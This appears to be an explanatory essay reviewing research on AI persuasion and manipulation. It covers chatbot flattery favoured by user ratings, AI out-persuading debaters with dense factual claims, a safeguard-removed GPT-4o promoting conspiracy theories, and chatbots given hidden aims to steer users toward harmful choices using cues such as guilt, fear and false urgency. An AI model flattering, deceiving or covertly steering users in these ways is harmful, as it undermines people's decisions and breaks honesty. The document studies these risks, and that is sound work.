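Suppose 85 percent of users don't notice or mind a chatbot's flattery and become 5 percentage points more likely to approve of its answer, while the other 15 percent become 20 points less likely. Average approval rises by 1.25 points, so training will favour the flattery even though the objectors react four times as strongly. If the flattery becomes so obvious that 40 percent object, average approval falls by 5 points and training will discourage it. This invented example shows how ratings could push a model towards flattery just mild enough for most people to accept. Users' scepticism would then remove crude flattery but leave the kind most of them don't notice or mind. The example doesn't address whether a model trained on approval would also find tactics that no human flatterer has used.

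The GPT-4o case suggests that ratings can fail to detect even crude flattery, because the trial results were positive. Public complaints and the company's own judgement stopped that update.

Ratings also leave out some of the people harmed by bad advice. If the chatbot wrongly tells the teacher that she owes her sister no apology, the teacher may give the answer a thumbs-up, but her sister can't rate it. The teacher may never find out that the advice was bad, since she can't see how the apology would have gone.

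Companies are less likely to profit from flattery when users can check the results. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, people felt they improved more at the task, and were more engaged, with the less sycophantic chatbot. A programmer whose code keeps crashing has good reason to prefer a chatbot that finds the mistake, so a company that sells to programmers has a reason to provide one.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem of sycophancy in personal advice, and want regulators to require tests for it before a model is released. OpenAI has said it will include such tests in its release process and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when users rate the model well. To help with milder flattery, the tests would need to use long conversations and the same app the public uses.

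## Does AI out-persuade people by new means or by more of the old ones?

Experiments on flattery can show whether it works, but not whether a model trying hard to change someone's mind would use it. One way to find out is to have AI and skilled humans persuade the same kind of people, then examine what the more persuasive side did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The work came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans it was compared with, including championship debaters, and it seems to have won mainly by giving more facts.

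### How the contest worked

In the first three experiments, each participant chatted by text with a randomly chosen partner, either a human or an AI, who argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants were not told which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people recruited online, 87 people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 debaters who had competed at world championships, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare in advance, and the researchers offered £1,000 bonuses to motivate them. They faced models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

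Participants rated their agreement with three statements about the policy on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic. The persuader's effect is the difference in percentage points between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation, adjusted for their initial ratings.

AI's effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points. If people in the control group ended at 50 on average, similar people who had talked to the persuasive AI would end at about 64. That average could come from many people moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so we can't tell from it what percentage switched sides.

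The canvassers achieved 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI. The elite debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI in their experiment. No individual human did better than the AI.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 debaters a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at important moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind.

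### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The AI wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

Making it wait was easy, but the models were bad at keeping to a word limit. The researchers therefore set a new limit each day to correct for the messages so far:

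limit = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words, and the model has averaged 63 over the first quarter of its conversations. The next limit is (51 − 15.75) / 0.75, or 47 words. If the model averages 47 words over the remaining conversations, its final average will be 51.

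| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It was the same kind of AI with the same instructions, so if the unrestricted AI's lead had come from a psychological trick unknown to people, the restricted one should have kept at least part of that lead. The restriction could still have prevented a trick that needs long messages, but the simplest explanation is that the unrestricted AI won by writing more.

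Participants' ratings of their partners suggest that the AI's extra words added more to its arguments and information than to its rapport with people. When the AI was restricted, its ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a hundred-point scale. Its ratings for how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points, and people found it more human.

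### Counting the claims

*Claim density* is the number of fact-checkable claims, such as "Rents rose by 8 percent last year," that a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12.

Claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 human and AI conditions. It also helped explain why some humans were more persuasive than others, and it predicted persuasiveness better than word count did. By contrast, the number of manipulative cues did not consistently predict influence in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments.

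The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims went with a similar gain. Going from 20 claims to 40 would help about as much as going from 5 to 10. A person typing replies might get from 5 to 10 with practice, but could hardly get from 20 to 40.

Claim density can't be the whole explanation, though, because the restricted AI made far more claims than the debaters and only tied with them. The AI made 12 claims per conversation. Coaching added about 1.6 to the debaters' count, a rise of 54 percent, which implies that they went from about three to between four and five. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the slow, short format made the AI less persuasive in some other way.

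The experiment also didn't vary the number of claims on its own, because the restriction changed length and speed too. The 89 percent is a correlation between group averages. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't show why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without thinking much about any of them.

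These possibilities differ in how manipulative they are. If a renter changes her mind because the fifteenth fact is about her own situation, the AI has found her a relevant reason. But the AI has taken advantage of a mental shortcut if she is only impressed by the number of facts.

### Why the AI relied on facts

In the three experiments on policy, the researchers instructed every model to persuade people with information, so the results can't show how a model would try to persuade people if it were free to use any method that worked.

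They chose that instruction because it had done best in an earlier comparison. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks people about their experiences and listens to the answers.

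Telling a model to give facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and deep canvassing had smaller effects than either. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion on average.

In the same project, the researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade, roughly imitation and reward training. Training open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations didn't clearly make them more persuasive. In the other method, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points and made a small model, with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

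Dalmiere and colleagues found almost the reverse, that imitation helped and preference training added very little. The chatbot in the 2025 experiments chose from several new replies at every turn, so there were more options to score.

Selecting for persuasion also led the open models to make slightly more claims, about 1.2 more per conversation. In this case, rewarding AI for changing minds led it to do more of something people already do. That is mild evidence against the idea that reward leads straight to new tactics, although picking the best of 12 ordinary replies is a very limited search for them.

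The 2025 experiments also suggest that how a model is trained matters more than its size. Models trained with ten times the computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. Personalisation added less than one point.

Newer models may make more claims even without being told to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion instructions from the 2025 experiments with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, up from 0.70 in those experiments. The newer model is the most likely explanation, but the paper didn't compare the two models under the same conditions.

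### Does AI persuade by sounding certain?

An earlier contest between AI and humans pointed to a different explanation. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some had a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer.

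People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for the human persuaders. Those figures include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so the quiz scores show the effect more clearly. People who worked alone got 70 percent right. They got 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders changed the scores less, to 78 and 62 percent.

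Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wording. Claude used more "maximisers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. This statistically explained part of Claude's lead and is psychologically plausible, since people tend to assume that a confident speaker knows more. But the paper acknowledges that counting words ignores their context. Some other feature that accompanied the maximisers may have been what persuaded people.

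A follow-up experiment already gave some reason for doubt. DeepSeek v3 used maximisers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

The 2026 contest gives a stronger reason to doubt that confidence explains AI's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the same kinds of words and found that AI used fewer maximisers than the human persuaders did. Allowing for these words in the analysis didn't reduce AI's lead, so confidence can't explain why it beat the debaters. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where there is one right answer and little time to argue for it, than in a debate about policy.

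The AI wrote more than the humans in both contests. In the quiz, Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14. Word count seemed to explain some of Claude's lead when Liu and colleagues analysed it alone, but not clearly when they included other features of the language. They didn't count factual claims, so their experiment doesn't test the claim density explanation.

### Getting people to give money

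People can change their opinion without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade them to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

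Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

The researchers told Claude to use another familiar method, explaining what a donation achieves in practice, as charity leaflets have done for generations. But participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on the other tactics they were asked about, including helping them plan when and how they would give, and moving from small commitments to larger ones. Door-to-door sellers use this last tactic, "small requests that grow". The ratings don't prove that Claude used it, because people who have been persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything.

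The number of factual claims an AI packs into a conversation explains donations less well than it explains changes in opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Packing a conversation with facts may therefore change opinions but do little to get people to act. For donations, the kind of fact seems to matter more than the number.

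### Facts that nobody has time to check

Some of the AI persuasion in these experiments was probably rational, based on true and relevant facts, and it may have left people better informed about policy.

Debaters already have a name for the dishonest version, the "Gish gallop", after a creationist who made more points in a speech than any opponent had time to answer. Anyone reading one of the AI's transcripts could easily recognise it, so it counts as an old tactic used on an unusual scale.

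Recognising that an AI is persuading with facts hardly helps, however. A compliment from a stranger or a sudden deadline is a reason to be careful, but doctors, teachers and honest friends also offer facts. A person who became suspicious whenever someone did so would have no good way to learn anything. She needs to know whether the facts are true, and checking 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation would take her 74 minutes at two minutes each.

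Participants in the 2026 contest didn't seem to notice when the facts were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims, like accurate ones, made people feel that they had learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, accounting for 89 percent of the variation rather than 75.

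Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but the things that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues don't think the false claims were what persuaded people. When they told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a short conversation runs out of good ones.

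A set of true claims can also be misleading. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about equally well in both directions. People thought the model promoting the conspiracy made stronger arguments and told them more that was new than the model arguing against it.

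Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It could still argue for the conspiracies, but its effect fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Checking each claim wouldn't expose this, because the claims are mostly true.

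The same experiments give two reasons to be less pessimistic. People who had moved towards a conspiracy theory were not much more willing to post about it, perhaps because they worried about looking foolish. And after the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But outside an experiment, whoever misled people is unlikely to correct them, so someone else would have to.

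### What people learn from being misled

People in the quiz lost some trust in Claude when it was often wrong. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice less often afterwards.

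In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people can fail to learn whether to trust a chatbot. Participants discussed five reasoning questions in turn with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation did learn, and went along with the chatbot that was always right 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback, participants went along with the chatbot that was always right 38 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 48 percent.

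The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. People answering alone got 70 percent of the quiz questions right, but only 47 percent of the questions that Jones and colleagues used, about what they would get by guessing. People can catch a chatbot's mistake when they already know the answer, but they usually ask for advice when they don't.

Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that facts are not the only old tactic that helps AI persuade people.

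### How much lasts

Most of AI's effect on opinions disappeared within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not significant) |

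About 14 percent of AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 percent of humans'. The remaining gap of 1.5 points was small but unlikely to be chance. The earlier 2025 experiments followed up sooner, after a month, and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the donation experiment, participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to Claude did not give detectably more than the others.

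The follow-up wasn't part of the original plan, so it deserves a little more caution than the main results. It still weakens two objections. If participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, there would be little reason for any effect to last for months. If the AI had merely overwhelmed people so that they couldn't think of replies, its influence should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders, because opinions people form without much thought tend not to last.

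A two-point effect from a single conversation is small, but many people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### When people can talk instead of type

The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing until their partner had replied. These rules stopped them from using AI to write their messages, but a real campaigner would have a file of facts ready to send. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better. Those people had volunteered for a paid study, and AI might not have the same effect on people who are barely paying attention during an election.

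Typing may be the most important restriction. The debaters produced 54 words in 95 seconds, including reading and thinking time. People usually speak at about 150 words a minute, so a debater could have said well over 200 words in that time. A talking AI would have to speak at roughly the same speed to be understood. If the AI wins mainly by delivering more facts, its lead should shrink considerably in a phone conversation, although it might still find the right fact sooner.

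No experiment has tested this properly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared text conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a video of a human arguing for immigration, and found no distinguishable difference in how far they changed people's views. The result fits the idea that humans persuade better when they can speak. But the model was much older than those in the 2026 contest, and the person in the video couldn't answer questions.

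So an AI that phones the retired teacher may have less of an advantage over a human caller than the contest suggests. If it wrote to her instead, it could answer every doubt immediately and at length, with more facts than she would have time to look up.

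## What do combining tactics and tailoring them to the person add?

In the contests over British policy, the researchers told the AI to persuade people with facts, but a manipulator would have no reason to use only facts. A chatbot writing to the retired teacher could combine them with flattery, guilt and a deadline, and tailor the mixture to what it knew about her. Combining and tailoring are separate abilities, although warnings about AI often treat them as one. A scammer could send everyone the same mixture, or tailor a single tactic to one person.

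### Why a mixture might get past familiar defences

People often learn defences one tactic at a time. The trials of inoculation videos, for example, taught and tested each technique separately. Such defences may work less well against a mixture, but this is an inference rather than a directly tested finding.

One tactic can block the defence against another. Checking a caller's authority takes time, which a false deadline takes away. The teacher could resist the deadline by waiting, but that is harder if the caller has made her feel she would be letting him down. If he has also praised her for being careful, she may feel she has already checked.

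Combining tactics also gives the manipulator more attempts. Suppose the teacher resists any one tactic 90 percent of the time. If a caller tries five tactics and the outcomes are independent, the teacher resists all five about 59 percent of the time.

On the other hand, five tactics give her five chances to become suspicious. If she has a 20 percent chance of noticing each one, she will notice at least one 67 percent of the time. If that makes her hang up, the caller would do better with fewer tactics. But if she only discounts the compliment and keeps listening, as people do with shop assistants, the extra tactics do him little harm.

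### A hidden aim, with and without a list of tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot does more harm when it can draw on a set of established tactics. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imagined decisions. Some made decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others about feelings, such as how to handle a quarrel with a close friend.

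Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping decisions, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the chatbot. They told the first, neutral version to act in the user's interest. They gave the second a hidden aim, with 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology, such as charm, guilt trips and urgency.

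| Chatbot | Money: moved to a harmful option | Money: moved to the good option | Feelings: moved to a harmful option | Feelings: moved to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim increased harmful changes by 33 percentage points for money and 30 for feelings. Both effects had a Cohen's *h* (a standardised difference between percentages) of 0.68, conventionally between medium and large. For money, the paper's abstract gives the neutral chatbot's figure as 35.8 percent rather than 28.3, but the reported effect sizes match the lower figure.

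Adding the list made almost no difference to these percentages (*h* of 0.06 or less), but its effect on the ratings was mixed. For money, the chatbot with the list lowered people's opinion of the good option by 0.84 standard deviations relative to the neutral chatbot, compared with 0.59 for the chatbot without the list. For feelings, the chatbot with the list lowered it slightly less than the one without, by 0.54 compared with 0.66.

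Combining tactics may still help, because the experiment never compared one tactic with several. It compared a chatbot that chose its own tactics with one that also had a list. The chatbot without the list could use any tactic that GPT-4o had learned from human writing, and was instructed to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before choosing one. The list probably added little because GPT-4o had already learned the tactics on it.

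The chatbot with the list mixed its tactics and mostly chose pleasant ones. "Pleasure induction", as Sabour and colleagues call it, made up 46 percent of its responses about feelings and 30 percent of those about money. Urgency, which scam warnings often mention, made up only 0.3 percent of its responses about feelings and 3 percent of those about money, so someone watching for pressure would have had little to notice.

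When the researchers asked for general impressions afterwards, 29 percent of the people who discussed money with this chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent of those who used the chatbot without the list. Textbook tactics may therefore be easier to spot, though each group had only about 39 people.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about the size of the main effect. The products were imaginary and had no brand names, so participants had little reason to stick to their first choice. The harmful changes include switches from one harmful option to another.

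The large 2025 experiments on political persuasion don't settle the question either, because each model used one strategy per conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the versions they tested. The most persuasive combinations also produced 22 factual claims per conversation instead of about 6, so much of the gain may have come from the extra claims.

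### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Sabour and colleagues gave all three of their chatbots, including the neutral one, the participant's personality traits, so their experiment can't show what that information added. Experiments that vary what information the model receives have had conflicting results.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people. In some of them, an OpenAI model wrote pairs of iPhone adverts, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts, and participants said which was more effective. Extraverts tended to prefer the advert written for extraverts. Of the 33 effects the researchers tested across the project, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

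But people may prefer the matching advert to its opposite only because the opposite puts them off, so their preference doesn't show that the matching advert would beat an ordinary one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies.

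The last experiment by Matz and colleagues did include ordinary adverts. ChatGPT wrote adverts for each of 297 people based on their most pronounced personality trait. Those who first saw a personal advert for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more than those who first saw an ordinary one. For Nike trainers, the difference was about $5 and not significant. The researchers suggest that there is more to tailor in an advert for a trip, since it can mention nightlife to one person and museums to another.

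The researchers originally planned to tailor messages to each person's whole personality profile. In their tests, however, ChatGPT wrote a separate sentence for each trait and never produced a message suited to the whole person. Combining and tailoring at once was evidently hard for a 2023 model, though newer models may well be better at it.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in favour of personalisation, from a debate experiment with 900 Americans. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the researchers gave the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

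The odds that participants would come to agree more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a human without them. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 26 to 161 percent. The same result is sometimes reported as 64.4 percent, which is the share of cases, excluding ties, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive. An article in Daily Maverick describes personalised content as 65 percent more persuasive, which looks like a misreading of that figure.

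The 81.2 percent also combines the advantage of AI over people with the advantage of knowing the six facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49 percent. That difference only just reached significance (p = 0.04), with 150 debates in each group. Human opponents did not detectably benefit from the same facts, perhaps because they had only minutes to use them.

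Other political experiments found little or no gain from tailoring. In Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4's messages changed people's views, but fitting them to the reader made no significant difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

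In experiments from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways to personalise a model's replies. They gave models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included such information, and used a scoring model to choose replies based partly on that information. The last two methods also used nine demographic and political details, such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a hundred-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

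| Experiment | What the model knew | Format | Compared with | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | One personality trait | One advert | An ordinary advert | $117 more for a trip, no clear gain for trainers |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Ten-minute debate | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds of agreeing more about 49% higher |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic facts | One message | A generic message | Not significant |
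| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions and reasons, sometimes demographic facts | Conversation of up to ten turns | Conversations without personalisation | 0.43 points |

The results probably conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. Matz and colleagues asked people how effective an advert was and what they would pay, while the political experiments measured changes in opinion. Someone may enjoy an advert that seems written for them without changing their mind.

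Conversation also makes the comparison less clear, because by the third reply even a chatbot that started with no information has read the person's objections and can answer them. That may be why knowing the person's opinion in advance added little in the 2025 experiments, where people could talk for several turns. In the debates, GPT-4 had much less opportunity to learn about its opponent because it wrote only one or two sentences at each of three stages. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between its personalised and ordinary arguments, and suspect that it used the facts about its opponent to choose which issues to raise. Advance information could be more useful when a chatbot has little time to ask questions, but no experiment has isolated this.

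The evidence better supports a small effect on political opinions, because the 2025 experiments were so much larger. They don't rule out a larger effect with better data or methods. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts repeat that their null result may be a lower bound, since they tested one model and one way of instructing it. A small average effect could also include a large effect on a few people, which would matter if training taught a model to single them out.

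### Does it help to know that a message is tailored?

People may still respond to tailoring after someone has pointed it out. In one experiment, Matz and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the adverts to suit particular personalities. This made no significant difference to which adverts people preferred.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested a more prominent warning. It built on *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, in which people rated real Facebook adverts as more persuasive when the wording suited how open they were to new experiences. Across three new studies, 1,767 people each saw five adverts that didn't match their personality and ten that did. On five of the matching adverts, a pop-up warned that the text seemed tailored to appeal to them, and it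 covered the advert until they closed it.

Participants still found the matching adverts more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. The studies were large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a 5 percent reduction. But they relied on participants' own ratings, so they don't show whether anyone's political views changed.

Orchinik and Rand's warning about chatbots did reduce persuasion, perhaps because it gave people a reason to doubt the model's claims. Learning that an advert suits your personality doesn't give you a reason to doubt its claims. If the teacher likes quiet holidays, a holiday advert that emphasises quiet is still useful to her.

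Carrella and colleagues also mention a study in which people became better at detecting targeted adverts after learning about their own personality. The study measured only recognition, so it doesn't show whether learning this also made them harder to persuade.

### Chatbots that remember

Most of these experiments gave the model a few facts and a single chance to use them. A chatbot that someone has talked to for a year may have information about her health, her debts and her quarrel with her sister, and about which kinds of argument she has accepted before.

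*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had no memory, another's received a summary of the earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, life and habits.

People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days went on, but just as much so when it remembered nothing about them. At first, the two personalised groups were less willing to follow its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know you too soon. That can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember in the first session. Both personalised versions also had extra instructions on how to tailor their answers,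 which may have made the advice less welcome.

Memory may have had two effects. After the last session, people whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions in a separate task, though no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal information also grew faster over the five days. Both findings are tentative because the researchers didn't plan these analyses in advance or correct for the number of comparisons. If the second finding is correct, a chatbot with memory could gradually collect better information for tailoring its tactics to the person.

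This chatbot was giving advice and had no hidden aim. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a model uses months of someone's conversations to change their mind, so the null results for personalisation provide little evidence about that case.

### When nobody else gets the same message

Personalisation could weaken people's defences even if it made no message more persuasive. People recognise old frauds largely because other people received much the same message and talked about it. Newspapers could warn readers about the Spanish prisoner fraud because the letters told similar stories, and ChatGPT's users could discuss its flattery with each other because they were all getting it. If a model writes a different private message for each person, people have less to compare, and the public may never learn to recognise the tactic.

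Some sources argue that personalised messages are harder for outsiders to scrutinise, but no experiment appears to have tested this. Daily Maverick makes the strongest claim, that a personalised message leaves "no trace" for journalists or the public to find. Carrella and colleagues argue that a party in an election could privately promise different voters contradictory things, and its opponents would have no chance to object. Matz and colleagues add that auditors would find it almost impossible to reconstruct what each person had seen.

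Varying the script could delay public warnings. Suppose a bank issues a warning once it has 100 reports of the same script, and one target in 50 reports a call. If every caller uses the same script, the bank will have enough reports after about 5,000 calls. If software spreads its calls evenly over 1,000 scripts, and the bank treats each script as a separate scam, no script will reach 100 reports until the software has made about five million calls.

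The available evidence is indirect and mixed. Carrella and colleagues could study targeted adverts because they had 1,552 real ones from Facebook, and private conversations don't produce a collection like that. But Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's personalised arguments had much the same style as its ordinary ones, so messages written for different people may have more in common than the argument assumes.

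"No trace" is also an exaggeration, because a victim may still have the messages on her phone and the company running the chatbot may keep the conversations. But it is hard to gather enough of these records to see a pattern.

How much that matters depends on what people look for. If a bank asked its customers where the caller wanted the money sent and ignored his story, it could treat all 1,000 scripts as one fraud and warn people after 5,000 calls. A pattern would be much harder to find in slanted advice about a sister or an election, because a thousand conversations might contain no common request.

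## Do people notice when a chatbot is steering them?

When a chatbot gives slanted advice without asking for anything, the user has to notice the slant herself. Suppose the retired teacher asks a chatbot which of two savings funds to choose, and somebody has told it to favour the riskier one. She expects advice because she asked for it, and nothing in the reply has to be false.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested situations like this with 10,101 people and the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Their nine experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

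### A model with a hidden goal

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much they supported police use of live facial recognition, or how they would divide $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

The first group read cards with short arguments that favoured one side. The second chatted for at least five turns with Gemini. The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal of moving the person towards a particular answer, but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The third group chatted with Gemini when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.

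Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of a bonus payment to a made-up campaign group. In the health experiments, they could spend the bonus on a trial of a made-up food supplement.

The cards were one-sided too, so the experiments measure what a chatbot adds to slanted reading material. They don't show how much it would sway someone who had read nothing, or whether Gemini would adopt a hidden goal by itself. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's announcement of the study, presents the findings as evidence about how people could misuse AI.

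The researchers chose eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list after asking outside experts which ones most threatened people's ability to decide for themselves.

| Cue | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or invents one |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the person feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting |
| Othering and maligning | Gives another group bad qualities, or blames it unfairly |
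| Doubt about surroundings | Makes the person distrust the people and institutions that inform them |
| Doubt about perception | Makes the person distrust their own judgement or memory |
| False promise | Offers a reward that it has no means of delivering |
| Social pressure | Pushes the person to go along with what others think or do |
| False urgency or scarcity | Claims that time or supplies are running out |

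Common advice also warns about tactics such as guilt, social pressure and urgency, but not about flattery, borrowed authority or small requests that grow.

### More cues, much the same effect

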